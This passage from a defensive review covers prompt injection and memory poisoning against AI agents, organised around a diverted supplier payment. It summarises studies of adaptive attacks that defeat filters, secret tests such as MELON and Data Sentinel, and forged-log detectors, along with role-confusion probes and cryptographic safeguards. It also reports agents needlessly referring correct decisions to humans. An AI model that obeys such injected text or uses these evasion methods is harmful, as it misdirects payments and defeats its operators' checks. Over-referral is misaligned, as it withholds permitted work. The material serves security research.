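All this training concerns instructions, but the supplier's email doesn't need to contain any. It can state an account number, which is the sort of information an agent is supposed to take from an email. Marking the email as data doesn't stop the agent from using the number. A useful label for facts, especially facts in memory, has to specify what the model may use them for.

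Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested labels of this kind in *When Memory Becomes Authority*. They built 350 pairs of customer-service conversations that differ only in who supplied one fact. In one version of an example pair, a customer mentions their home city while asking about a cancellation policy. In the other version, the customer doesn't mention the city, but a tool result includes a third party's report of it. The customer later makes a request that requires the fact, which the agent has to retrieve from memory. The agent should act if the customer supplied the fact and hold back otherwise.

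Memories could carry one of three labels: "Authorized" if the user had stated or endorsed the fact, "Attested" if the assistant had asserted it, and "Unendorsed" if it came from a tool. The prompt included the rule that an unendorsed fact could not fill in a protected part of an action without confirmation. The table gives averages for seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| What the model saw | Unauthorised actions | Authorised actions completed |
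|---|---|---|
| The bare fact | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The fact with its source in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The bare fact and a warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The bare fact, with every memory labelled "Unendorsed" | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| The bare fact with the correct label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The fact with its source in words and the correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

An action counted only if the agent called the right tool with exactly the right values, so even authorised actions succeeded only about half the time. When given only the bare fact, the agents acted just as often without authority as with it. The general warning reduced both kinds of action. Correct labels stopped nearly all the unauthorised actions without losing any of the benefit.

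GPT-5.4 mini took 33.1% of the unauthorised actions when given the bare fact with a correct label, and 13.4% when also given the source in words. The other six models took at most 1.7% in either condition.

Those labels came from the benchmark. Zhan and colleagues also ran a complete system in which Qwen3.7-Max read each conversation and picked the message that best supported each stored memory. Ordinary code then converted that message's role into a label. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 to none, while the agent completed 140 authorised actions, compared with 139 before. The 350 cases come from only 50 conversations, so the true rate of unauthorised actions could be as high as about 7%. The model that picks the supporting message has to read the attacker's text, so an attacker might be able to influence the label.

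*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) reports much less encouraging results. An agent that controlled access to a computer system received a false memory that a user called Alice was an administrator. When the memory stated this without hedging, all five models granted 81% of requests, the highest rate possible given the mix of requests. Attributing the claim to "a user" lowered the rate to 47% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 79% on GPT-4o mini, but didn't change it on the other three models. A forged attribution to the "system of record" left the rate at 81% on all five. When the memory described Alice as "probably" an administrator, the rate fell to zero on the two Claude models and to 24–40% on the others. The models responded to how certain the memory sounded, which whoever writes the memory can control.

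Kwon also tried a passive tag stating that nobody had verified the record.

| Model | Wrong grants, false memory, no tag | Wrong grants, false memory, tag | Needless referrals to a human, correct memory, tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 18% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 33% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 71% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 77% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 77% | 0% |

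The models most influenced by the tag also referred many correct decisions to a human. Explicitly telling the agents to distrust the memory eliminated the wrong grants, but they then referred every decision, even when the memory was right.

The two studies' findings are more alike than their headline figures. In both, naming the source in words did little. Kwon's agents referred everything to a human when every memory carried the same warning, and Zhan and colleagues' agents did almost nothing when every memory was labelled "Unendorsed". A label shared by good and bad memories gives the model no way to tell them apart. The labels that were effective varied by source and came with a rule about what each one permitted, but Kwon's tag had no such rule. The models also matter, since three of Kwon's five date from 2024. Kwon's scenarios were also small and artificial, and the test of wrong grants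 used 15 of them.

Shub Argha got an intermediate result in a test at the software company Arcade.dev. Warning an agent that stored context came from another agent cut one class of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Your agent’s memory is a software supply chain* calls this "a large improvement and a terrible security boundary". The post doesn't name the models, define contamination or give the number of trials, so the result is hard to compare with the others. Still, if a defence fails a third of the time, an attacker who can try several times is likely to succeed.

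### How a model tells who is speaking

Even when a source label is correct, the other text a model reads can also affect how it treats a passage. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines the internals of models to find out how they identify a passage's source. The runtime wraps each passage in role tags, which mark it as system text, user text, the model's own reasoning, the model's reply or a tool result. In ordinary conversations, the tag and the style nearly always match. For example, text in user tags reads like a user's questions, and text in reasoning tags reads like reasoning. A measurement based on such conversations couldn't separate the effect of the tag from the effect of the style.

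Ye and colleagues separated them as follows:

1. They took passages of ordinary web text and made five copies of each, one inside each kind of role tag.
2. They ran the copies through a model and recorded its internal state at every token.
3. They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to work out from the internal state which tag surrounded the token. The words were identical in all five copies, so the probe could learn only what the tags did to the model's internal state.
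4. They applied the probe to real conversations and attacks, which it had never seen.

For each token t, the probe gives a probability for every role. "Userness", for example, is

Userness(t) = P(user | hₜ)

where hₜ is the model's internal state at that token. There are similar scores for tool text and for the model's own reasoning.

The researchers first tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on a short conversation about gardening. With the correct tags in place, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning, while the user's messages scored 3%. When the researchers removed all the tags, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they wrapped the entire conversation in user tags, the reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text, so the tags made almost no difference.

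The same thing happened with user and tool text, the roles that matter most for agents. Ye and colleagues took user messages from 200 real conversations and put them inside tool tags, as if they had come from a web page. Across four models, the messages scored 76–88% as user text and never more than 20% as tool text. Internally, the models represented text that sounded like a user much as they represented text that came from one.

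To find out whether this affects behaviour, they hid a command to upload a file of secrets in web pages that an agent had to summarise. They put the same command in 212 different framings, some of which declared that the text came from the user. They ran 1,000 attempts and grouped them by how strongly the command registered as user text. The agent obeyed 2% of the time in the lowest group and 70% in the highest. The relationship held after they accounted for the role each framing declared.

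They also tested passages that imitate a model's private reasoning and argue for a harmful request. These attacks succeeded 61% of the time. When another model rewrote the passages in a neutral style but kept the argument, the success rate dropped to 10% and the average reasoning score dropped from 79% to 29%. Absurd arguments worked almost as well as plausible ones, which suggests the models treated the text as conclusions they had already reached.

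The probes covered only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and only the companies that run the largest hosted models can probe those models' internal states. Changing a text's framing or style may also change how persuasive it is, so role confusion may not explain the whole effect. But the probe scores predict which attacks will work before the model generates any text, so they are probably related to the cause.

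A runtime can therefore label every source correctly and still not control how the model interprets the labels. A label is a trust anchor in the runtime, but the model treats it as one cue among many, and the attacker writes most of the others. In the supplier's case, the attacker can't remove the tag that identifies the email as a tool result, but can include a sentence that sounds like the owner approving the new account. The model may then treat that sentence as the owner's approval.

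*When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that providers train models to give more influence to text in privileged roles, so a runtime that wrongly labels outside text with one of those roles gives that influence to the attacker.

### The case for better training

Defenders of labels can reply that role tags alone are a weak version of their proposal. The models that Ye and colleagues tested received only a tag and had to rely on training to interpret it. Zhan and colleagues put a readable label next to each memory and explained what it allowed, and six of seven recent models almost always complied with the label. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) compares such labels with rules that the runtime enforces, using six models.

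More capable models also seem to read cues about reliability better. In Kwon's tests, GPT-5.4 granted nothing when a memory used words such as "probably" or "might". It was also the only model that largely discounted hearsay phrases such as "rumor has it" and "reportedly", with a grant rate of 5% across the group. Four of the five models in Kwon's main tests treated claims marked "reportedly" as plain statements of fact.

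Training could also improve. The flaw in SecAlign came from where the researchers placed the attacks in their training examples, and changing the placement fixed most of it. Wallace and colleagues proposed giving the tokens at each privilege level their own embeddings, the numbers that represent a token when it enters the model. Every token would then carry a mark of its source that no wording could remove, which is closer to the telephone companies' separate network. Researchers could use Ye and colleagues' probes to check whether such training changes how a model represents roles or only teaches it to recognise more attacks.

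For a personal assistant summarising articles, a model that respects labels 98% of the time may be good enough, and it is more flexible than a fixed rule. That rate is harder to accept for payments, because the remaining 2% may not be random. The facts in Zhan and colleagues' benchmark were plain statements that did not imitate a label or the user's voice. An attacker who knew about the labels would try to imitate both.

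## What happens to these signals when the attacker adapts

A businesslike tone, a plausible work log and a good record help distinguish honest text from hostile text, as long as attackers aren't trying to imitate them. The four views disagree about what happens once attackers try. People who judge content or train models expect these signals to weaken but stay useful, while people who enforce provenance expect a determined attacker to get through eventually.

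### What imitation does to the odds

Suppose 1% of the entries that reach an agent's memory are hostile. A mark of good faith, such as a correct invoice number in a suitably dull email, appears on 90% of honest entries and 5% of hostile ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an entry with the mark is hostile:

P(hostile | mark) = (0.01 × 0.05) / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.90) ≈ 0.0006

That is about 0.06%, or one entry in 1,800, so the mark looks like excellent evidence. But then attackers find out what the system looks for, and put the mark on 90% of their entries too:

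P(hostile | mark) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.90) = 0.01

The 0.90 cancels, so the chance that a marked entry is hostile is 1% again, the same as before checking the mark. The honest writers and the detector haven't changed. The mark is informative only while hostile and honest entries show it at different rates, and attackers control one of those rates. If they manage the mark half as often as honest writers do, the chance is 0.5%, so the mark still has some value. If they show it every time, the chance is 1.1%, and the mark becomes very slight evidence that an entry is hostile.

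Out of 10,000 entries, 100 are hostile. A system that accepts everything with the mark lets in five of them at first and 90 after the attackers adapt. It then accepts 90% of hostile entries and rejects 10% of honest ones, and these rates add up to 100%, which fits the limit Hossain and colleagues proved. If nobody updates the estimate, the system keeps treating marked entries as 18 times safer than they are.

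Economists call a version of this problem costly signalling. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, an employer can infer something about a worker's ability from a degree, even if the course taught nothing, because able people need less effort to finish it. Similarly, a mark of good faith can remain useful against attackers who know about it if producing it costs them more than a successful attack brings in, and honest writers can still afford it. The right wording fails that test badly, because a language model can produce it for a fraction of a cent and a diverted invoice may be worth thousands of dollars.

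### Twelve defences, attacked on purpose

The arithmetic doesn't show how hard it is for an attacker to learn the mark. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested adaptive attacks on twelve published defences. Most of these had reported attack success rates near zero. Ten of the defences target prompt injection, and two target jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get harmful answers out of a model.

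The team ran every attack as a loop, in one of four ways. In each round, the attacker proposed some text, scored how well it worked, and used the best attempts to propose better ones.

- Gradient methods use the model's internals to work out which words to swap. The team considers them unreliable on language models and used them against only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning trains a model to attack. The attacking model had five tries per session, saw the defended system's reply and a score after each one, and learned from whatever scored best.
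- Search uses a language model to rewrite earlier attempts, eight candidates at a time, while another model comments on each and marks it from 1 to 10. The limit was 800 queries per scenario.
- More than 500 people entered a contest with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it handled their text.

The table shows what search achieved on AgentDojo. All but the last column are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

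| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed | Adaptive attack succeeds on GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% |
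| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% | 56% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% |
| MELON (secret test) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% | 71% |

GPT-5 Mini best illustrates how testing with a fixed attack can mislead. The fixed attack scored 0% against it both with each of these defences and with no defence, but the adaptive attack beat the undefended model in 75% of scenarios. A developer who had tested any of these products on GPT-5 Mini with the fixed attack would have reported a perfect result that the product did nothing to produce.

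The two prompting defences did little to stop the attacker. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Repeating the request didn't help against the successful attacks, because they presented the attacker's task as a step that the request required. Spotlighting did no better on Gemini, but Nasr and colleagues describe a version that uses delimiters, which Hines and colleagues had advised against, so the result is weaker evidence about the encoding method of Hines and colleagues.

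Defences based on training did about as badly. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of about 2% on AgentDojo, but the search attack reached 96%. Reinforcement-learning attacks succeeded in every case the team tried against StruQ and against Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks. Most of the successful texts imitated system-level messages, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge a passage's role by its style. Nasr and colleagues don't conclude that training is hopeless, and point out that in image recognition it did make models robust when developers searched for new attacks during training, though only against the kinds of attack they searched for. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign instead trained models mostly on attacks prepared in advance.

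Many of the texts that got past the filters read like office procedure, such as a policy that says to log the request or a record that needs an update before anyone can see it. Real companies send messages like these all day, so a filter strict enough to catch the forgeries would also block a lot of ordinary mail, and better engineering may not fix this. The Protect AI and PIGuard filters had already cut the share of tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

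### Secret tests that nobody had to steal

Two of the twelve defences rely on a secret, which makes them seem closer to a trust anchor. Both failed without the attacker needing to steal the secret.

Data Sentinel passes outside text to a detector model, with instructions to ignore the text and repeat a secret word. An injected instruction should distract the detector, so the system rejects the text if the word doesn't appear. Nasr and colleagues rewarded their attacker when the main model did the attacker's task and also when the detector still repeated the word. The winning text redefined the user's task as one step in the attacker's task, rather than ordering the model to abandon it. The detector repeated the word, and the main model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

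MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the tool results and not from the user, so MELON flags it. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time even when the attacker didn't know MELON existed, because some of the texts it found happened to work only during the real request. Given a description of the defence, the attacker soon found conditional text that triggers the tool call during the real task but not during a summary, and the success rate rose to 95%.

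Data Sentinel and MELON each keep the wording of a test secret, but an attacker can pass the test without knowing that wording, whereas getting past a password requires producing the secret itself. The attacker only has to steer the model without causing the particular reaction the test detects, and there turned out to be many ways to do that.

### Persistence, and the limits of the test

At least one human contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that people and the search attack both tried, while search succeeded in 69% of them. Depending on the model and defence, between about zero and 44% of individual human submissions worked, and for GPT-5 Mini the share was usually around 1% or lower. So a defence can stop 99% of attempts and still be broken when many people have time and a prize to win.

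These attackers had it easier than most real ones. They could query the defended system hundreds of times, and when the search attack targeted filters, it received the detector's confidence score after each try. The team skipped AgentDojo's banking tasks as unrealistic, so the supplier's invoice has no direct counterpart here. The team also left out designs in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any outside text, because attacks on them were bound to fail in most of its scenarios. Those designs suit fewer tasks, but they give the attacker no signal to imitate.

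### Rewording a forged log

Karamchandani and colleagues had already conceded that rewording defeats SENTINEL, their defence against forged reasoning logs. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, measured how quickly. They rebuilt SENTINEL's Reasoning Guard, which scores each entry mainly on its wording, and automated the attacker:

1. A language model receives the list of things SENTINEL looks for. It writes eight short notes, each implying that a required safety check has already happened and each avoiding the listed phrases and numbers.
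2. A program runs the notes past SENTINEL and tries them on the agent.
3. The attacker learns which notes SENTINEL caught and which ones got through but failed to convince the agent.
4. It writes another batch, and stops once ten notes have passed both tests.

The feedback in step 3 matters because it shows whether to make a failed note less blunt, if SENTINEL caught it, or more specific, if the agent ignored it.

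The attacker hardly needed the loop. The attack succeeded against all three models within the first batch of eight notes, and the first note worked on both GPT models.

| Model running the agent | Original forgeries, with SENTINEL | Forgeries reworded by hand, no defence | Forgeries reworded by hand, with SENTINEL | Machine-written notes that worked, with SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 98% | 100% | 77% |
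| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 44% | 44% | 62% |

The machine-written notes did exactly as well with SENTINEL as without it. The last column counts notes rather than trials, covers only the health-records agent, and comes from a search that stopped once it was succeeding, so it isn't a success rate in the usual sense. The comparison with and without SENTINEL is still fair.

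Rahman and Kim also infer that the threat grows as models improve, which they call a capability paradox. The forgeries they reworded by hand fooled the two GPT models almost every time, but Llama 3.1 8B less than half the time. They argue that a reworded note only implies that the check has been done, and a stronger model is better at inferring this.

Three models, all from 2024 and two from the same company, are weak evidence for this pattern. The machine-written notes don't show it, since they misled GPT-4o less often than the smaller GPT-4o mini. A newer model might infer a check from a hint even more readily, or it might treat the hint as poor evidence that a check took place. GPT-5.4's caution about hearsay in Kwon's tests slightly supports the second possibility.

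Rahman and Kim's measurements of honest logs are more convincing. Unlike Karamchandani and colleagues, who found no false alarms, they included genuine records in the style of an audit log, and SENTINEL rejected them. As a result, the agent ran a third of the checks it could legitimately have skipped. Rahman and Kim also built a simple anomaly detector that scores how similar a note's words are to those in the agent's past notes. Genuine notes scored between 0.111 and 0.286 and reworded forgeries between 0.100 and 0.294, so no threshold can separate the two groups. The forgeries succeeded 85% of the time on both GPT models. A more sophisticated detector might find a gap, at least until an attacker started optimising against it. Rahman and Kim's own remedy ignores wording and relies on the runtime's log of which checks actually ran.

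### How newer models hold up

Developers have worked hard on prompt injection since those models came out, and newer models resist it better. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong attack in late 2025 got past Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Rates for competing models were as high as 92%.

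Anthropic reported results from 2026 in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September. On a benchmark run by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time on one attempt and 1.0% within fifteen. Within fifteen attempts, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best model from any other company, and between 24% and 53% against most of them. The improvement over Opus 4.5 is clearly large, but its exact size is hard to determine because Opus 4.5 was tested on a different benchmark.

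These attacks are still fixed, though, and nobody tuned them to Fable 5.1. Gray Swan collected 1,804 of them from public contests in which people attacked other models, and chose the ones that transferred best between models. Anthropic warns in the September document that static benchmarks can give a false sense of security, citing Nasr and colleagues.

Anthropic reports results from Shade, a Gray Swan tool that improves its attacks through search and reinforcement learning. Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic ran the models with and without probes, which inspect tool results and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. All three models in the table used extended thinking.

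| Model | Attempts that succeed, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Attempts that succeed, probes | Scenarios broken, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

The fixed and adaptive tests rank the models differently, so someone choosing by the fixed benchmark would pick the model more vulnerable to the adaptive attacker, Shade. On the fixed benchmark, attacks succeeded within fifteen attempts 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.8% against Opus 5. Shade succeeded more than three times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Opus 5.

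When certain safety filters trigger, Fable 5.1 passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. On the fixed benchmark, this happened in about half of the coding runs and made no difference to robustness. Anthropic's discussion of these fallbacks doesn't give a similar breakdown for Shade. In the July tests, Shade succeeded in 7.03% of attempts on Opus 4.8, so some of the successful attacks counted against Fable 5.1 may have been against Opus 4.8. Shade's success rate against Opus 5 was 0.56% in July and 2.68% in September, which is a good reason not to mix figures from the two documents.

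The results also don't settle Rahman and Kim's paradox. They seem to support it in that Sonnet 5 is the hardest of the three to attack and Fable 5.1 is the most capable, but in July the very capable Mythos 5 was at 0.45%, close to Sonnet 5.

Shade is also less adaptive than it could be. Gray Swan trained it on these scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the new ones. An attacker who practised on Fable 5.1 would presumably do better. But Anthropic points out that a real attacker rarely knows the exact task in advance or has 200 tries at it.

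Attack success also depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Opus 4.6, from February 2026, never succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 200th-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

### A zero, and then a different kind of attack

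The most encouraging result is from July, when Anthropic tested Opus 5's browsing in 129 web environments, with ten attempts at each. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 environments. With auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, they succeeded in none. The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection, though it also noted that OpenAI had admitted the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved.

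Zero out of 129 environments is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. A bigger concern is that the browser attacks were developed by testing Opus 4.7 and then reused on newer models, according to Anthropic's September document. They still work on some newer models without safeguards, so they aren't weak, but reusing them doesn't show how auto mode would perform against an attacker who set out to beat it.

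*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test Anthropic commissioned of its programming agent, Claude Code, in auto mode. An outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded an attack success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for that system and succeeded roughly 60–80% of the time, on a small sample.

Rehberger's attack contained no instruction to do anything harmful. The user asked for a summary of a web page, but the page wouldn't load normally, so the agent downloaded an archive. It refused to run the unknown program inside and wrote a small script of its own instead. But it ran the script in the unpacked folder, where the script loaded a file that Rehberger had planted. Each step was the sort of thing a competent programmer does when a download fails. A probe that looks for injected instructions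 had nothing to find, because Rehberger had left the instruction out rather than disguising it as a trustworthy one.

### What imitable signals are still good for

Defenders of detectors can fairly object that most attackers are not like Rehberger. Nasr and colleagues agree that filters block unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks and belong in a broader defence. Suppose a filter stops 98% of fixed attacks but only 10% of adaptive ones. If one attacker in twenty adapts, 6.4% of all attacks get through, far fewer than with no filter. If half of them adapt, 46% get through. A signal that anyone can imitate can therefore greatly reduce average risk, but the reduction depends on who is attacking, and valuable targets attract people who are willing to adapt.

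The 2026 Shade tests strengthen this case. The probes cut successful attempts on Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters, and on Opus 5 by an even larger share. Anthropic had earlier reported that improved safeguards cut successful attacks on Opus 4.5 in the browser from 8.0% to 1.4%, against an attacker with 100 attempts per environment. These results are strong evidence that training and filters still have some effect once an attacker adapts, although Nasr and colleagues' results on older models can easily be read as showing that they have none.

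These signals do not guarantee that an agent will resist an adaptive attacker. If every attempt on Fable 5.1 with probes had the same 2.05% chance of success, 200 attempts would break 98% of scenarios. Shade broke 45%, so some scenarios are more vulnerable than others. All 200 attempts failed in 22 scenarios, while the other 18 were much weaker than the average suggests. An attacker who can find out which tasks are weak will target those. Otherwise, the attacker may send the same email to a thousand companies, and at a 2% success rate about twenty of their agents would comply.

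Detectors also make attackers use more queries, though not always many more. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 queries with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. About 30 extra queries take an automated attacker very little effort on a private copy of the system. They are riskier if each one has to go to a real company, where someone may notice a string of odd emails.

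These signals probably hold up best in investigation. In the Bayes example, 1,085 of the 10,000 entries lack the mark, and a reviewer who reads only those finds 95 of the 100 hostile ones. After the attackers adapt, 1,000 entries lack the mark and only ten of them are hostile, so reading them is no better than reading entries at random. But once an attack comes to light, an investigator can write a new test for the attacker's wording or pattern of writes and search the whole store with it. The attacker can't adapt to that test, because the text is already in memory and can't change.

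The damage also depends on which checks an entry with a good score can skip. Suppose the company phones the supplier's known number before it uses any new bank account. If entries without the mark get an extra review as well as the call, an attacker who learns to fake the mark avoids only the extra review. If entries with the mark skip the call, 90 of the 100 hostile entries will skip it once the attackers adapt, and the company would have been safer without the mark.

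## Trust anchors an attacker cannot forge, and what each one proves

The third view is that a payment should depend on facts recorded where the attacker can't write. The agent can still read the supplier's email and form an opinion about it, but that opinion doesn't determine whether the money is released.

*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) offers a theorem that, for any fixed filter that admits notes to an agent's memory based on their content alone, an attacker can write a false note that gets through. The proof has a gap, because a filter that rejected every note would admit no false ones. But an agent with that filter would have no memory. For a useful filter with no outside knowledge of the facts, the conclusion is hard to avoid, since a false note can read just like a true one.

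### Four conditions

A trust signal has to meet four conditions to work as an anchor.

1. The attacker has no way to write it. FARMA's attacker could fill in the source and trust labels of the forged log entries.
2. It covers exact content or an exact action. If the owner approves a payment and the account number then changes, the approval should lapse.
3. It is fresh. A genuine approval of last month's invoice must not release a second payment this month.
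4. Something outside the model checks it before every consequential action. Kwon's warning tag failed this condition, because it left the decision to the model.

The word "every" matters in the fourth condition because an attacker can use any channel left unchecked. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes a program that discards unsigned memories before the model reads them. The program doesn't inspect tool results, so an attacker who can't get a false claim through in a memory can still deliver it in a fake tool result.

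*Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes a memory system that labels each entry by the channel it came through. The user's messages rank as trusted, while web pages, tool output and writes from other agents rank as untrusted. A writer can label an entry below its own trust level but never above it. The label doesn't depend on whether the entry is true, so an untrusted entry may be accurate and a trusted one wrong. This makes the label less useful, but it also lets a simple program assign it without first working out what is true.

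The table applies the same questions to seven candidates.

| Anchor | What it proves | What it doesn't prove | What an attacker must break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin label set from the channel | The text arrived by this route | That the text is true | The runtime, or the login that protects the channel |
| Keyed hash (HMAC) | A holder of the secret key tagged exactly this text | That the text is true or still current | The key, or the judgement of someone entitled to write |
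| Digital signature | The holder of one private key signed exactly this text | That the signer is honest or competent | The private key, or whoever certifies it |
| Hash-chained log | Nobody has altered earlier entries since a known later one | That the entries were true, or that the latest ones are all there | The log's signing key and any outside copies of its hashes |
| Hardware attestation | A genuine chip started this exact software | That the software behaves well | The chip's keys, or its start-up process |
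| Approval over a separate channel | Someone with the owner's device approved this exact action | That the owner was right to | The device, or the owner's attention |
| Agreement of independent sources | Several sources give the same value | That they didn't all get it from one place | Several sources, or one that they share |

An anchor therefore forces the attacker to find another target. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) identifies the remaining targets in a design that combines origin labels, approvals and independent sources. To turn an untrusted note into a payment, the attacker has to forge an origin label or take over either two or more independent trusted sources or the channel through which the owner approves payments. Wording the note better doesn't help with any of these. However, the result assumes that the runtime has properly authenticated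 each channel, so a tool server with a stolen login would still count as trusted.

### Tagging the supplier's note

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, and changing a single character produces a completely different string. Anyone can compute a hash, though, so an attacker who edits a note can replace its hash as well. An HMAC prevents this by mixing in a secret key. Sharma's version covers a note's content, session and time. To follow the supplier's email, suppose the runtime covers its origin instead of its session:

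tag = HMAC(key, content ∥ origin ∥ time)

The symbol ∥ joins the fields together. The stored note might look like this, with a made-up tag (a real one usually has 64 hexadecimal digits):

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Content | The supplier's new account is 4471 |
| Origin | Outside email |
| Time | 3 March 2026, 10:42 |
| Tag | 9f3a… |

Suppose an attacker breaks into the memory store and changes "outside email" to "owner" in a note. When the agent next retrieves the note, the runtime recomputes the tag, gets a different result and discards the note. The attacker can't work out the matching tag without the key, and a random guess has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of being right. The runtime has to keep the key out of the model's context, because a prompt injection could otherwise make the model reveal it.

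Replaying an old note works better. Suppose the owner typed in the supplier's previous account two years ago, and a former partner of the supplier still controls that account. If the partner can write to the store, they can delete the newer note and put the old one back. The tag is still valid because every field is as the runtime wrote it. The time in the tag shows the note's age, but this helps only if the runtime has a rule about age. A stronger remedy is to include a version number in the tag, keep the latest number somewhere the attacker can't write, and reject any note with a lower one.

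In the third attack, the attacker uses the forged email to get the agent to record account 4471 in a note, without tampering with the store directly. The agent is allowed to write notes, so the runtime tags this one correctly, and the tag then protects a false statement from tampering.

Sharma tested two kinds of attack in 15 scenarios on an agent that answered questions about company policy. An outsider who wrote false policies straight into the store succeeded in 14 or 15 of the 15 scenarios without a defence, and in none when the runtime checked tags. A legitimate user who planted the same policies through ordinary conversation succeeded in 14 or 15 scenarios even with the tags. The agent answered 90% of ordinary questions correctly with or without the tags.

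The zero result against outsiders is more reliable than a zero from a detector, but it covers very little. *Instruction Self-Arbitration* points out that a record rejected by its check never reaches the model, so the result doesn't depend on how the model behaves. *MemLineage* (2026), another signed memory system, has four security goals, and signatures alone achieve only the first, keeping out entries from unknown writers.

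In the supplier's case, the tag does preserve one useful fact, that the number came from an outside email. A gate could block the payment on that basis, provided the origin is still recorded after the agent rewrites its notes.

### Signatures between organisations

Anyone who can check an HMAC can also forge one, because both take the same key. This is fine within a single company, but two companies that share a key can't prove to anyone else which of them wrote a message. With a digital signature, the signer keeps a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

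Signatures need extra fields to meet the conditions on exact use and freshness. In *Agent Identity URI Scheme* (Rodriguez, 2026), organisations issue signed tokens stating what each of their agents may do. Each token carries an expiry date and can name the only recipient entitled to accept it, which prevents reuse elsewhere. Someone who steals an organisation's signing key can issue tokens for any of that organisation's agents, but not for agents of other organisations. Rodriguez states that a token shows what the issuer signed, but not that the agent is competent.

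In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) measured which attacks checks like these stop. Agents in a simulated network of organisations signed their requests and presented certificates from their own organisation. The system also compared each agent's model, tools and system prompt with approved versions before the agent ran. The researchers tried 14 kinds of attack on five mostly small, older models, with about 75 trials for each kind. The table shows six of the 14 kinds.

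| Attack | Stopped without checks | Stopped with all checks | What the checks look at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no credentials | 20% | 100% | The signature on the request |
| Expired certificate | 54% | 100% | The certificate's dates |
| Another model swapped in | 0% | 100% | The approved model |
| Altered system prompt | 27% | 100% | A hash of the approved prompt |
| Repeat of a processed transaction | 15% | 75% | The transaction number |
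| Prompt injection | 51% | 52% | Nothing relevant |

Without the checks, an attack failed only when the model refused it. The checks had no effect on prompt injection because the hostile text was in notes that a legitimate agent, running its approved model and prompt, had good reason to read.

The check for repeated transactions ran outside the model, but it looked for the transaction number in a database entry the model had written, and some models left the number out. A gate that relies on the model to supply the evidence only partly meets the fourth condition.

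Nguyen and Husain also keep a hash-chained log of what the agents do. Each entry's hash includes the hash of the entry before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ ∥ hₙ₋₁)

If someone edits an entry in a hash-chained log, its hash changes and every later hash stops matching. In the team's tests, the log exposed edits and forged signatures but not the deletion of the latest entries, because nothing recorded how long the log should be. Someone who stole the signing key could also rebuild the whole chain. Regularly sending the newest hash to an outside party would make both attacks much harder. Even an intact log shows only what someone wrote in it, not whether it was true.

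### What hardware can show about a running model

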